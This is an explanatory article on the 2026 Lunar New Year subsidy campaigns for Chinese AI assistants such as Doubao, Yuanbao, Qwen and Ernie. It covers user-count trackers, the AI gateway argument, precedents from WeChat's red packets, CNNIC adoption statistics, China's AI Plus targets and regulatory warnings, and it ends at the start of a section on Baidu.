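# Doubao and the 2026 Lunar New Year contest between China's AI assistants

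## What happened over the 2026 Lunar New Year?

In January and February 2026 four of China's largest internet companies, Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance, gave away cash, shopping vouchers and prizes to people who used their AI assistants. An AI assistant is a consumer app or feature that uses a large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, to answer questions and carry out tasks. Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba announced budgets totalling 4.5 billion yuan, or about $655 million, and ByteDance separately offered cash draws and more than 100,000 prizes. On 25 February the Reuters journalists Pan and Goh named ByteDance's assistant, Doubao, the winner. Doubao had passed 100 million daily users on 16 February, the eve of the Lunar New Year, according to AICPB.com, which tracks the use of Chinese AI apps.

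### The companies and their assistants

All four companies had a large older business, and each tied its assistant to that business.

Baidu, which runs China's leading search engine, offers Ernie Assistant (Wenxin in Chinese) inside its search app. Baidu (2026) reported that in December 2025 the app had 679 million monthly users and the assistant had 202 million. Pekingnology's *China's Spring Festival AI war* (2026) pointed out that Baidu counts people who press the Ernie button in its search engine, so the 202 million are part of the search audience. In 2023 Baidu became the first of China's big platforms to release a product like ChatGPT, but it lost its lead early. Fortune (2024) reported that by May 2024 Doubao had more regular monthly users on Apple devices in China than Baidu's assistant.

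Tencent owns WeChat, China's most popular messaging app, which also handles payments. WeChat and Weixin, the version for mainland China, had a combined 1.418 billion monthly users at the end of 2025 (Tencent, 2026). Tencent's assistant, Yuanbao, was much smaller. It had nearly 33 million monthly users in September 2025, according to Caixin's *China’s AI App Developers Lure New Users With Digital Red Envelopes* (2026), and much of its earlier growth had come after Tencent added a model from the Chinese startup DeepSeek.

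Alibaba's main business is online shopping. Its other services include food delivery, travel bookings, event tickets and a grocery chain, and people can pay for all of these with the Alipay app. In November 2025 the company named its assistant Qwen (Qianwen in Chinese), after the family of language models the app runs on. The Qwen app had 100 million monthly users by the start of February, according to Yang's *2026年春节红包大战打响* (2026) in the China Securities Journal.

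ByteDance, which makes the short-video apps TikTok and, for mainland China, Douyin, launched Doubao in August 2023. Doubao was the country's most popular assistant going into the holiday. It had 155 million weekly users in December 2025, according to data from the research firm QuestMobile cited in Caixin's *ByteDance Joins Alibaba, Tencent in Lunar New Year AI Giveaway War* (2026). TechNode's *ByteDance’s Doubao reaches 100M DAU with minimal marketing spend* (2025) cites people familiar with ByteDance's internal data who said that more than 100 million people already used it daily. If they were right, Doubao had crossed the threshold in the Reuters headline about two months before the holiday.

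ByteDance therefore had a lead to defend. Tencent and Baidu, in Yang's account, hoped that the holiday would let them catch up.

### The holiday, the red packets and the Gala

The Lunar New Year holiday, known in China as Spring Festival, ran for nine days in 2026, from 15 to 23 February, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *9 Days off in a Row For Upcoming Spring Festival Holiday* (2026). New Year's Eve fell on 16 February and New Year's Day on 17 February. Spring Festival is China's longest and busiest holiday, and technology companies regularly launch promotions around it.

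Many of those promotions borrow the custom of the red packet, also called a red envelope or *hongbao*. At Lunar New Year, older relatives traditionally give younger ones cash in a red paper envelope. Tencent introduced a digital version in 2014 that let WeChat users send money to friends and family, according to IMD's *The red envelope war in 2018*. In the 2026 campaigns, companies gave money to users of their apps. A typical user opened the assistant, claimed a packet or completed a small task, and received a sum that depended largely on luck. Yuanbao's winners could transfer the money directly to their WeChat balance.

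News reports often call Alibaba's offer a "red envelope" as well, but Alibaba mostly handed out vouchers, which users could apply to an order but not withdraw as cash. People could collect Tencent's money without buying anything, but they had to place an order to benefit from Alibaba's 25 yuan.

Every Lunar New Year's Eve, families across China watch the Spring Festival Gala together, a variety show produced by the state broadcaster, China Central Television. Official figures for the 2026 show, collected by Pekingnology, give an average of about 325 million people watching or listening in any one minute and 79% of the national television audience. In *2026 Spring Festival Gala amass record 13.5b new media views*, written for China Daily, Chen (2026) reported 677 million viewers across all platforms by midnight. That number is probably larger because it also includes people who watched for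 a while and left, whereas the 325 million covers only those tuned in at the same moment.

Companies compete for a place in the broadcast. Tencent was the Gala's official distributor of red packets in 2015. In 2026 ByteDance's cloud-computing arm, Volcano Engine, was the Gala's exclusive AI cloud partner, and ByteDance used the partnership to put Doubao on screen. Alibaba and Baidu backed smaller New Year galas. Alibaba sponsored those of four regional broadcasters, in Shanghai, Zhejiang, Jiangsu and Henan, and Baidu became the main AI partner of Beijing Satellite TV's gala.

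### Daily, weekly and monthly users

Nearly every claim about who won relies on a count of active users. An app's daily active users (DAU) are the people who open it at least once in a day, and its weekly and monthly active users (WAU and MAU) are those who open it at least once in a week or month. Each person counts once, so someone who opens the app thirty times in a month adds no more to the monthly total than someone who opens it once and deletes it.

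If ten people open an app every day of a 30-day month, and another 300 open it once each, ten per day, the app has 20 users on any given day, 80 in any week and 310 in the month. If the 300 occasional users instead all come on the same day, because the company is giving away coffee, the monthly total is still 310 and the daily average is still 20. But the app has 310 users that day and ten on each of the other 29 days.

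The real apps had similar gaps between daily and monthly users. After its campaign, Tencent announced that Yuanbao had passed 50 million daily users and reached 114 million monthly users, figures repeated in Nikkei Asia's *ByteDance comes out on top in China's Lunar New Year battle* (2026). The Qwen app's gap was wider at the start of February, when it had 100 million monthly users by Yang's account and fewer than 10 million daily users by AICPB's estimate. Headlines about the contest used both measures, although reaching 100 million daily users is very different from reaching 100 million monthly users.

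### From the first cash to the last voucher

Baidu and Tencent announced their giveaways on the same day, Sunday 25 January. Baidu began paying the next morning and Tencent a week later. Alibaba announced its plan late on 2 February and started on the 6th. ByteDance presented its own campaign on 10 February, when all three rivals were already handing out money.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Announced sum | What users received |
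|---|---|---|---|
| 26 January | Baidu's campaign for Ernie Assistant starts | 500 million yuan | Cash red packets of up to 10,000 yuan |
| 1 February | Tencent's campaign for Yuanbao starts | 1 billion yuan | Cash red packets of up to 10,000 yuan, including 100 cards worth the full 10,000 |
| 6 February | Alibaba's campaign for the Qwen app starts | 3 billion yuan | Vouchers of 25 yuan for orders placed through the assistant, at first mainly for tea and coffee |
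| 10 February | ByteDance announces its campaign for Doubao | More than 100,000 prizes, plus cash | |
| 15 February | The nine-day holiday begins | | |
| 16 February | China Central Television broadcasts the Gala; ByteDance gives out its cash and prizes through Doubao | | Cash red packets of up to 8,888 yuan; robots, drones, 3D printers and the use of cars |
| 17 February | New Year's Day; Tencent's campaign ends | | |
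| 25 February | AICPB publishes its user estimates and Reuters reports them | | |
| 3 March | Alibaba's extended voucher offer ends | | |
| 12 March | Baidu's cash offer ends | | |

The sums were small for most people. Only a few won the top prizes of 8,888 and 10,000 yuan (about $1,300 and $1,460), and the voucher Alibaba gave each user could buy a bowl of noodles or a cup of coffee, as The Information noted that week.

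The lead in Apple's ranking of free downloads in China changed several times during the contest. Yuanbao pushed Doubao out of first place on 1 February, within hours of Tencent's campaign starting. The Qwen app took the top position on 6 February, the day its vouchers appeared. When ByteDance announced its campaign on 10 February, the Qwen app was still first, Doubao was second and Yuanbao had fallen to sixth. On Lunar New Year's Day the leader was Afu, a medical assistant from the Alipay operator Ant Group, which was also paying new users. Yuanbao, Doubao and the Qwen app followed in that order, according to Caixin's *China's Tech Giants Wage Lunar New Year Subsidy War* (2026). The chart is a poor guide to who was ahead, because it ranks apps by new downloads, and an app that people already have on their phones can gain many daily users without rising in the ranking.

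On 14 February, before the holiday began, the State Administration for Market Regulation, which enforces China's competition rules, summoned seven large platform companies and warned them against "excessive competition".

The Gala took place two days later. Performers and hosts repeatedly brought Doubao into the show, and a host invited viewers to take part through the app. ByteDance counted 1.9 billion interactions with Doubao on New Year's Eve, the number in the headline of Caixin's *ByteDance’s Doubao Dominates Spring Festival Gala With 1.9 Billion AI Interactions* (2026).

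Most accounts, including Yang's, give 17 February as the end of Tencent's giveaway, but Wallstreetcn's *Spring Festival AI Battle Review* (2026), a summary of research by the bank Morgan Stanley, gives 23 February. Alibaba had also planned to stop on 17 February, but it extended its vouchers several times, finally to 3 March. Baidu kept to its original closing date of 12 March.

When Reuters reported a winner on 25 February, two of the four companies were still paying out. Pan and Goh used AICPB's estimates for Doubao, Yuanbao and the Qwen app, and did not include Baidu. They named Doubao the winner because it had the most daily users at its peak, and they thought the Gala partnership had probably helped. In its comments on the data, AICPB put less emphasis on a single winner. It credited Doubao with the most visibility, Yuanbao with a fast gain from cash, and the Qwen app with "the strongest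 retention", meaning that it kept more of its users after the peak. The Qwen app was also the one app of the three whose vouchers were still running.

Trackers disagree by tens of millions about how large these audiences were. AICPB had Doubao passing 100 million daily users at its peak, while QuestMobile's count, cited in Michigan Public's *China's AI chatbots are advanced and versatile — and begging for more users* (2026), exceeded 144 million. The winner also depends on the measure. Doubao had the most users on New Year's Eve, while the Qwen app lost the smallest share of its users over the following days.

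## Why did the companies pay people to use AI assistants?

The people who claimed the red packets and vouchers brought the companies almost no direct revenue. The Information wrote during the holiday that China's big technology companies had not yet worked out how to get people to pay for AI services. Martin Lau, Tencent's president, said on the company's results call of 18 March 2026 that American companies can sell subscriptions to consumers, but that this option is hardly available in China. The companies therefore expected their assistants to make money indirectly. If people got used to starting everyday tasks by asking an assistant, its owner would gain influence over what they bought and how they paid for it. An app in this position is known as an AI gateway.

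### The AI gateway argument

Someone who wants a milk tea delivered normally opens a delivery app. The company behind the app decides which shops appear at the top, sells advertising and offers its own way of paying. With an assistant that can place orders, the customer asks for a milk tea, picks from a few nearby shops the assistant suggests, and pays without leaving the conversation. The assistant's owner now chooses the shops and the payment service. The delivery company still carries the tea, but as a supplier that can no longer show the customer advertisements or other offers. If it dislikes the owner's terms, the owner can send the order to a competitor.

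Alibaba demonstrated this on 15 January, a few weeks before the holiday, when Wu Jia, a vice president, asked the Qwen app on stage for 40 cups of bubble tea. According to Alibaba (2026), the app placed the order through the company's own delivery service, Taobao Instant Commerce, and took payment inside the chat. Meituan, a competing delivery company, had no chance at that order. The same reasoning applies to flights, hotels and taxis. Kyle Chan, who follows Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, said in a Michigan Public story that Alibaba sees the AI model as "the starting point" for almost everything else people do online.

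The Asia Society's Center for China Analysis argued that whoever controls the interface people open by default also controls the later revenue and the data on user behaviour that help improve the models. More users would then mean a better assistant, which would attract more users. Chai (2026), in *Alibaba Recreates Alibaba*, expected only two or three assistants to survive. If so, a company that waits until assistants are profitable may be too late to have one of them.

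In December 2025 ByteDance and the phone maker ZTE released the Nubia M153, a 3,499-yuan phone with Doubao built into the operating system. Doubao could operate other companies' apps much as a person would. Caixin's *ByteDance Riles Smartphone Ecosystem With AI Pitch* (2025) describes the official demonstration, in which Doubao compared prices across competing shopping apps and booked restaurants. Within days, some owners who used Doubao to run WeChat saw a warning about an abnormal login environment and lost their connection, according to *WeChat, Chinese Banking Apps Block ByteDance's New AI Mobile Agent* (Li, Lv and Zheng, 2025). Alibaba's Taobao and Alipay also restricted the phone. ByteDance switched off Doubao's control of WeChat and later limited what it could do in financial and gaming apps.

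It is hard to tell how much of this resistance was commercial. Tencent denied taking any targeted action, and an assistant that can operate a banking app is a security risk. Banks, which do not compete with ByteDance for shoppers, also blocked Doubao. But Caixin found app developers worried about their business model, which depends on keeping people inside each app, and most phone makers refused to give Doubao such deep access, partly because they wanted to build similar features themselves. Whatever their motives, the companies behind the apps could refuse to work with an assistant, so it can order reliably only from its owner's services and those of willing partners. This gives a large advantage to a company that already runs shops, delivery and payment.

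Lau disputed the gateway argument on the March call. He called a single-minded focus on chatbots "overly simplistic" and said that chatbots compete largely with search apps, rather than with every other app. He compared AI to the early internet, when the browser seemed to be the only way in and the search engine the only point of distribution, until smartphones brought many apps. Lau expected AI to spread out in the same way, and gave the example of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent (a program that carries out tasks for its user) that can work with many models.

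Lau had an interest in playing down the threat, since Tencent's assistant was well behind Doubao and he was speaking to investors. Tencent was also preparing in case he was wrong. *From increasing spending to WeChat Agent* (Huang, 2026) reported that Lau had confirmed plans for an agent inside WeChat that would carry out practical tasks as well as chat.

### What each company stood to gain or lose

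Alibaba had the clearest prospect of a return, because it already owned many of the services that an assistant could sell. It also had a lot to lose if shoppers started with another company's assistant. Someone who asked Doubao for shoes might still buy them on Taobao, but ByteDance would decide whether Doubao suggested Taobao.

ByteDance already had the most popular assistant, but its older business, Douyin, relies on holding people's attention with a feed of recommended videos. Sun (2026), on the business site TMTPost, warned that AI might disrupt this model. She said ByteDance was responding by trying to "seize new gateways", developing almost any software or hardware that might become one. The Doubao phone fits that description.

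Tencent faced the risk that people would stop turning to WeChat first. Dao Insights' *Big tech, Red packets and the race for AI user loyalty* (2026) called Tencent's campaign defensive because the company's advantage in traffic might shrink if people got into the habit of taking their problems to Doubao or the Qwen app. Pony Ma, Tencent's chairman, acknowledged at a January staff meeting that the company had been slow to act on AI, as Sun (2026) reported in another article.

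Baidu had the most to lose if Lau was right that chatbots compete with search. It kept Ernie Assistant inside its search app, one tap from the ordinary results. *Baidu integrates AI into search as rivals pursue superapp ambitions* (Cheng, 2026) compared this to Google building its Gemini assistant into Gmail and Android. Baidu also needed to improve its reputation. Dao Insights noted that critics had found its AI products unready and its earlier red-packet campaigns expensive and clumsy.

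The companies therefore spent out of both hope and fear, as the title of the Reuters commentary *China's AI freebies are a show of fear and greed* (Oman Observer, 2026) suggests. The commentary described the giveaways as part of a long series of Chinese price wars, including one over food delivery in 2025 that ended when regulators stepped in. In those earlier price wars, though, the companies were competing in businesses with paying customers.

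### WeChat's red packets of 2014 and 2015

Tencent had used New Year money once before to catch up with a stronger rival. It launched WeChat Pay on 5 August 2013, when Alipay was about ten years old and far ahead. Many people sent messages on WeChat, but Tencent also needed them to trust it with their bank details. Zhou (2015) wrote in *Lucky Money Goes Digital* that WeChat invented its red-packet game for the 2014 holiday to gain payment users.

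When a user sent a packet to a group chat, the app could divide the sum at random among those who claimed a share, so friends scrambled to open it. Users had to link a bank card to send a packet. Recipients could accept small packets without a card, but they needed one to withdraw the money or to receive a packet above a certain size, according to TechNode (2015). South China Morning Post's *WeChat red envelopes help drive online payments use in China* reported that recipients could also leave the money in WeChat and spend it on train tickets or taxi rides. They learned to pay with the app by doing this, and people who had linked cards for packets could use them for later purchases.

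Much of the money came from the users themselves, so Tencent did not have to provide it. Kang Lipo, a radio editor whom Zhou interviewed, gave away 639 packets worth 4,484 yuan over the 2015 holiday and received 444 worth 3,852 yuan. He lost 632 yuan overall but enjoyed himself so much that he and his old classmates met for dinner afterwards. During the first campaign, which lasted seven days in 2014, more than 8 million people opened WeChat Pay and linked a card, according to Pekingnology, and users claimed about 40 million packets.

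In 2015 Tencent added a giveaway during the nationally televised Gala. WeChat users shook their phones at certain moments for a chance to win money or coupons. WeChat counted 11 billion shakes that evening, with a peak of 810 million in one minute at 10:34 pm, according to China Daily (2015).

The usual figure for the giveaway is 500 million yuan, but accounts differ on what it includes. Zhou reports 500 million yuan in cash plus 3 billion coupons. TechNode counts cash and coupons together and says they came from participating businesses, such as the retailer JD.com and the phone maker Huawei, so Tencent itself may have spent much less than 500 million yuan. The American venture capital firm a16z puts the cost of sponsoring the show at only $8 million.

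The number of people who linked a card in 2015 is also less certain than later accounts suggest. a16z credits the campaign with payment details from more than 200 million users. TechNode, writing nine days after the broadcast, reported 200 million linked accounts as a rumour and added that WeChat denied having disclosed the figure. TechNode still judged the campaign an efficient way to win payment users. The red packets made Tencent a serious competitor in payments, although WeChat's service was still far smaller than Alipay at that point.

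At Tencent's annual meeting on 26 January 2026, the day after the company announced Yuanbao's giveaway, Ma told staff that he hoped to recreate the success of WeChat's red packets. Wallstreetcn's *Yuanbao AI Spring Festival 1 billion red envelopes!* (2026) also reported his remark that AI was Tencent's only significant investment. On the same day, Tencent began testing a group-chat feature for Yuanbao. EyeShenzhen (2026) noted that the company had deliberately chosen the date, exactly 12 years after WeChat's red packets first appeared. George Chen, an analyst at the Asia Group in Hong Kong, said in Michigan Public's story that "history is repeating" and that the old contest over payment apps had given Chinese online shopping a big push.

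### DeepSeek and the standings in December 2025

DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, shortly before the Lunar New Year, and Cheng wrote that the company reshaped the competition over the holiday. DeepSeek rose because of the quality of its model, whereas newcomers such as the chatbot Kimi had won attention a year earlier with aggressive marketing. eHangzhou's *Tech giants jockey for super AI gateways in festival campaign* (2026) concluded that a company needs more than subsidies for a lasting advantage.

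DeepSeek's surge also showed the larger companies that a holiday could upset the rankings, and they had reason to expect another attempt in 2026. The Asia Society reported before the holiday that ByteDance and Alibaba both planned to release major new models during it, and that DeepSeek was preparing one for around the same time. A company that spent money on only red packets or only its model risked losing attention to its rivals.

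By December 2025 Doubao was well ahead. QuestMobile's counts of weekly users were as follows:

| Assistant | Weekly users, December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Doubao | 155 million |
| DeepSeek | 82 million |
| Yuanbao | 21 million |
| Qwen app | 9 million |

Doubao had more than seven times as many weekly users as Tencent's Yuanbao and about 17 times as many as the Qwen app. DeepSeek had almost four times as many as Yuanbao, despite having far fewer resources than Tencent.

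QuestMobile's figure of 9 million weekly users for the Qwen app is hard to reconcile with Alibaba's own. In mid-January, Alibaba announced that the app had passed 100 million monthly users within two months of its launch. Nine million users a week would add up to at most about 45 million a month, even if each week's users were all new. Either the app grew extremely fast around the New Year, or Alibaba and QuestMobile were counting different things. By either company's figure, Qwen had fewer users than Doubao, which the Asia Society put at about 163 million monthly users.

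### Does the comparison with WeChat hold?

The bluntest critic of Ma's plan was Sun (2026), in *Even a 1 Billion Yuan in Red‑packet Giveaway*. She argued that the red packets of 2015 got people to verify their identity and link a card, which they only had to do once, and that their social ties then made WeChat Pay hard to leave. Users have no such ties to an assistant. In her example, a user who wins 200 yuan from Yuanbao and then needs help with a difficult piece of programming can switch within seconds to another assistant that does it better. She compared this to Internet Explorer, which Microsoft included with Windows but which still lost to Google's faster Chrome browser.

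The card was probably a weaker tie than friends, because people could link the same card to Alipay as well. A person can send a WeChat packet only to someone else on WeChat, so each new user makes the service more useful to the others. Economists call this a network effect. On Tencent's March call, Lau ranked connections between consumers as the strongest source of these effects, followed by connections between consumers and content creators, then those between consumers and businesses. A private conversation with a chatbot lacks the strongest kind, because it makes no difference to one person which assistant a friend uses. Ma seems to have understood this problem, as Sun (2026) quoted him as saying that Yuanbao's new group feature would start from Tencent's "existing relationship networks".

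Sun went further and predicted that the smartest model would always win. The December standings support that less clearly. DeepSeek had become popular because of its model, yet by the end of the year Doubao had almost twice as many weekly users, and the Asia Society attributed part of Doubao's lead to its place inside Douyin. Huang also reported Lau's remark that many people had kept using Tencent's Yuanbao, even though the experience was not very good, because it worked closely with the company's other services. Lau gave no figures and, as Tencent's president, is not a neutral witness, but his claim is plausible because many everyday questions do not require the best model.

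Links to shopping and payment could tie users to an assistant, somewhat as the bank card tied them to an app in 2014. For someone who already uses Alipay, the Qwen app can find their location and delivery address and take payment with one tap, as Michigan Public described. ByteDance could not easily copy this without Alibaba's consent, as it had found with its phone. But the tie is limited, because someone can order tea through the Qwen app and ask Doubao everything else. Lau also ranks a connection between a consumer and a business as the weakest of the three.

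An assistant's memory might keep people using it for longer, because they have to explain less to an assistant that has stored their earlier conversations and preferences than to a new one. This advantage grows with use, so it would be small for someone who had used an assistant for a week to collect red packets. Lau included private data among the features that protect a service from competitors, although he was talking about Tencent's established businesses rather than Yuanbao.

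The remaining explanation is habit, which Dao Insights identified as the real aim of Tencent's giveaway. Dao Insights wrote of earlier campaigns that "cash can buy attention, but not loyalty", and the Reuters commentary in the Oman Observer also called one-off subsidies a poor way to build loyalty. Li Hao, a 19-year-old delivery driver, said in Michigan Public's story that he ordered one free milk tea through the Qwen app, then went back to Doubao and never used Qwen again. His case suggests that people form habits with assistants even though they could switch in seconds, but one driver is weak evidence about millions of users.

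People who had no favourite assistant yet were a more promising target. Caixin reported that the companies wanted to reach older consumers and those in smaller cities, who had been slower to take up new technology.

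## How widely was AI used in China, and what did the government want?

When Baidu and Tencent announced their giveaways in January 2026, more than half of China's population had not recently used generative AI, the technology behind the assistants. *第57次中国互联网络发展状况统计报告* (2026), the 57th statistical report from the China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), gives the official count of 602 million users in the second half of 2025, or 42.8% of the population. CNNIC published the figure on 5 February, according to Xinhua's *China's internet user base hits 1.125 billion as AI adoption surges* (2026). Alibaba began handing out vouchers the next day.

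### Counting the users

The number of generative AI users in China had more than doubled in a year, with most of the increase in the first half of 2025, when DeepSeek's model became famous. Newsgd's *China's generative AI users double to 515 mln* gives the figures for June 2025. The latest number comes from a separate CNNIC report on generative AI, released on 29 September 2026.

| Date | Generative AI users | Share of population | Increase over six months |
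|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 249 million | 17.7% | |
| June 2025 | 515 million | 36.5% | 266 million |
| December 2025 | 602 million | 42.8% | 87 million |
| June 2026 | More than 700 million | More than 50% | About 100 million |

CNNIC gets its survey figures by calling random mobile and landline numbers in all 31 provinces, regions and municipalities of mainland China and interviewing residents aged six and over. It then weights the answers to match official population statistics. For a proportion such as the share of people online, it gives a maximum error of 0.64 percentage points at 95% confidence, or about 9 million people. The growth during 2025 was far larger than this margin.

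However, CNNIC defines users loosely, counting anyone who had used a generative AI product or service at least once in the previous six months, including an assistant built into a phone. About 86% of users had used a separate AI app, and 41.4% had used a phone's built-in assistant. The four assistants in QuestMobile's December ranking had at most 267 million weekly users between them, fewer than half of CNNIC's total.

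Users of stand-alone AI apps spent an average of 143 minutes in them in December 2025, or less than five minutes a day, according to QuestMobile data cited by CNNIC. Internet users as a whole were online for more than four and a half hours a day. Among AI users, 76% said they used AI to answer questions, while 30.6% said they used it for help with daily life, the category closest to ordering a milk tea through an assistant. The companies could therefore hope to gain by getting existing users to do more with an assistant, as well as by attracting new users.

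The June 2026 figure is less certain than the earlier ones. Wang (2026), in *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人*, called it an estimate. Zheng (2026), in *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人！最新报告发布*, said the report used the latest survey data, but Zheng's percentages for how people use AI match those of December 2025 to the decimal point, so CNNIC probably reused the older answers for that part.

If the estimate is right, the half-year that included the giveaways added only slightly more users than the half-year before. The campaigns may still have brought in many new users, since growth might otherwise have slowed as fewer willing newcomers remained. But many people who claimed a red packet or voucher must already have been in CNNIC's count, and moving them from one assistant to another would not change the national total. Monthly use was lower than the six-month count, with TechNode (2026) reporting QuestMobile's figure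 of 499 million monthly users of stand-alone AI apps in May.

### Who was missing?

AI still had far fewer users than the services the companies wanted to connect it to. The table uses CNNIC's counts for December 2025. The population shares for payment, shopping, search and food delivery are calculated from those counts.

| Service | Users | Share of population |
|---|---|---|
| Internet | 1,125 million | 80% |
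| Online payment | 1,017 million | 72% |
| Online shopping | 937 million | 67% |
| Search engines | 782 million | 56% |
| Food delivery | 630 million | 45% |
| Generative AI | 602 million | 43% |

About 415 million more people paid online than used AI. They already had a phone and a way to pay, so they were a large potential audience for an assistant that could place orders.

The number of search users fell by 96 million during 2025, which was bad news for Baidu. CNNIC wrote that AI search had affected both the audience and the revenue of traditional search engines. This supports Martin Lau's view that chatbots compete mainly with search. But some of the fall may reflect changes in how people answered the survey, which also recorded 38 million fewer online shoppers even though online retail sales were rising.

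Age made a large difference. CNNIC gives the age breakdown of internet users and of AI users, and dividing one by the other shows roughly how many internet users in each group had tried AI:

| Age | Internet users | AI users | Share of internet users who used AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6–19 | 204 million | 159 million | 78% |
| 20–29 | 144 million | 128 million | 89% |
| 30–39 | 208 million | 132 million | 64% |
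| 40–49 | 181 million | 91 million | 50% |
| 50–59 | 214 million | 61 million | 28% |
| 60 and over | 173 million | 31 million | 18% |

Of the 523 million internet users who had not used AI, about 295 million were 50 or older. Only 16 million were in their twenties, so a company that wanted more young adult users mostly had to attract them from other assistants.

Older people had begun to catch up in AI use before the holiday giveaways. The share of AI users who were under 40 fell from 74.6% in June 2025 to 69.7% in December. Over those six months, the number of users aged 40 and over grew by about 52 million, compared with about 35 million for those under 40. The number aged 60 and over rose by 9.4 million, to 30.9 million.

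Another 279 million people did not use the internet. Among those aged six and over, 47.9% said they did not know how to use a computer or the internet, and 30.2% gave limited education as a reason, such as not knowing pinyin, the Latin-letter system many people use to type Chinese. CNNIC argued that AI devices that understand speech and images could help people with little schooling get online. They would still need a phone and help using it before they could use a voucher in an app.

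The gap between regions is harder to measure, because CNNIC published no breakdown of AI users by province or between town and countryside. Its other figures suggest that rural people were less likely to use AI. In rural areas, 69.5% of people used the internet, compared with 85.1% in towns and cities. Among people online, 57.8% of urban residents and 33.2% of rural residents had mastered at least one of the digital skills in the survey, such as installing software or checking whether online information is true. The companies' interest in smaller cities fits this pattern, although many small cities count as urban in these statistics.

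### What the AI Plus targets say

The government also wanted more people to use AI. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a policy known as "AI Plus", which calls for the use of AI in six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, public well-being, governance and international cooperation. Its numerical targets for adoption take up one clause each. In *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见* (2025), the State Council set this goal for 2027:

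> 新一代智能终端、智能体等应用普及率超70%

A close translation is "penetration of new-generation smart terminals, AI agents and other applications above 70%", where a smart terminal is a device such as a phone. The target for 2030 uses the same wording but raises the figure to 90%. For 2035, the State Council set only the general aim of a new stage in an "intelligent economy and intelligent society", without a percentage.

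The words "and other applications" are missing from the translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and from the State Council's own English summary. Both mention only terminals and agents. The Chinese text leaves the list open with the character 等, which means "and so on". A chatbot that only answers questions is hardly an agent, but it might count as another application. An assistant that orders and pays for a meal fits the description of an agent much better.

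"Penetration" translates 普及率, which can also mean "adoption rate". CNNIC uses the same word for the share of the whole population that used generative AI in the past six months. The State Council's target clause does not specify whether to count people, households, companies or devices, how often someone must use a product, or what makes a terminal "new-generation". Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, took the 2027 target to mean more than 70% of people in China and compared the required pace of adoption to that of WeChat Pay and Alipay between 2015 and 2018.

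On that reading, and by CNNIC's definition of a user, China would need about 985 million AI users by 2027, close to the number of people who paid online in December 2025. The 2030 target would require about 1.27 billion, more than the total number of internet users CNNIC counted that month. Either the government expected AI to help many more people get online, or it meant a different measure.

The choice of measure can change the result substantially. CNNIC's usual figure for internet use is 80.1%, but an appendix to the same report gives 91.8% for an indicator that the International Telecommunication Union uses to compare countries. Counting companies would give yet another result. CNNIC cites a survey by the research firm IDC in which the share of Chinese industrial companies using large models and agents rose from 9.6% in 2024 to 47.5% in 2025. Without a definition, officials will have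 considerable freedom to decide whether China has met the targets.

### Did the policy lead to the giveaways?

There is no public evidence that officials told the largest internet companies to pay people to try AI, or that public money funded the campaigns. The timing could suggest a connection, since the campaigns began five months after the State Council called for mass adoption in August.

Tencent's leaders talked about AI assistants in commercial terms. Executives might not disclose political motives, but Tencent had run New Year giveaways more than a decade before AI Plus, so it did not need such motives to run another.

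Journalists mostly described the contest as a commercial one. Caixin wrote that the companies' subsidies were meant to accelerate the adoption of AI, which the State Council also wanted. This shared aim is weak evidence that the government instructed the companies, because a company that wants more users for its own assistant will usually increase AI use as well.

The follow-up policies that CNNIC lists mainly concern sectors other than consumer apps, and include plans for AI in manufacturing, energy and health care. The Ministry of Commerce and other departments also issued guidance on digital consumption, which is more relevant to the companies' apps, but CNNIC describes it as general support for the market.

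AI Plus may still have helped indirectly. Because there was a national target, companies could present a giveaway as a way of spreading AI, which was probably easier to defend than another round of cheap takeaway meals. This is an inference from the policy's aims, and it would explain why the companies felt free to spend but not their motive for doing so.

### The regulator's warning

Another part of the government was trying to stop companies from spending so much on price competition. Chinese officials use "involution" (*neijuan*) to mean competition in which companies keep cutting prices or raising subsidies until hardly anyone profits. The food-delivery war of 2025 was a prominent case. According to CNNIC, the authorities intervened over excessive subsidies, and the three main delivery platforms jointly promised on 1 August to resist destructive competition. Food delivery still gained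 37 million users that year, more than any other major online service that CNNIC tracked except generative AI.

The State Administration for Market Regulation acted again just before the 2026 holiday, holding talks with seven platforms on 13 February and announcing them the next day. Cheng (2026), in *Market regulator asks internet giants to avoid aggressive promotions, cutthroat competition*, listed the platforms as Alibaba, ByteDance's Douyin, Baidu, Tencent, JD.com, Meituan and Taobao Flash Sale, Alibaba's delivery service (also called Taobao Instant Commerce in English). The regulator told them to obey the laws on unfair competition, prices, consumer rights and e-commerce, and to strengthen their internal compliance.

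The list therefore included all four companies in the AI contest. It also included JD.com and Meituan, which were not in the contest but competed with Alibaba in food delivery. The reported demands concerned promotions in general, and the choice of companies suggests that the regulator was concerned about delivery and shopping subsidies at least as much as AI.

On the same Friday, the regulator issued guidelines to help platforms comply with antimonopoly law. They identify eight kinds of high-risk conduct, including collusion through algorithms, forced exclusivity and selling below cost, according to Caixin's *China Takes Aim at Online Platforms’ Monopolistic Practices* (2026). Caixin's *Beijing Pressures Internet Platforms to Rein in Cutthroat Competition* (2026) treated the talks and the guidelines as parts of one effort. Of the three kinds of conduct, selling below cost most closely resembles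 Alibaba's offer, since a 25 yuan voucher could make a cup of tea free. Tencent's and Baidu's cash, which required no purchase, fits that category less easily.

The giveaways continued after the warning. ByteDance still gave out cash and prizes on New Year's Eve, three days after the talks, and Caixin described subsidies continuing through the holiday. Alibaba extended its vouchers to 3 March. The regulator may have made the companies more careful about the terms of their offers, but this is hard to tell from the outside.

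Regulators continued to scrutinize promotions after the holiday. CMS's *China regulatory update*, a law firm's review of enforcement in 2026, lists "promotional practices involving new technologies" among regulators' concerns, a category that could include AI giveaways. In June, Beijing's city regulator ordered five shopping platforms, including Alibaba's Taobao and Tmall and ByteDance's Douyin, to correct their promotions for the 618 mid-year sales, as Lu (2026) reported in *Beijing Watchdog Tells Alibaba, JD.Com, Other E-Commerce Giants to Fix 618 Campaign*. The order did not concern AI assistants.

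## What did Baidu's 500 million yuan buy?

Baidu was the first of the four companies to hand out money, and its results are the hardest to measure. Its separate Ernie app gained about 1.2 million weekly users at its peak and lost most of them within a week. But most people who use Baidu's assistant do so in the company's search app, and only Baidu knows how many of them came because of the money.

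### Cash for trying AI features

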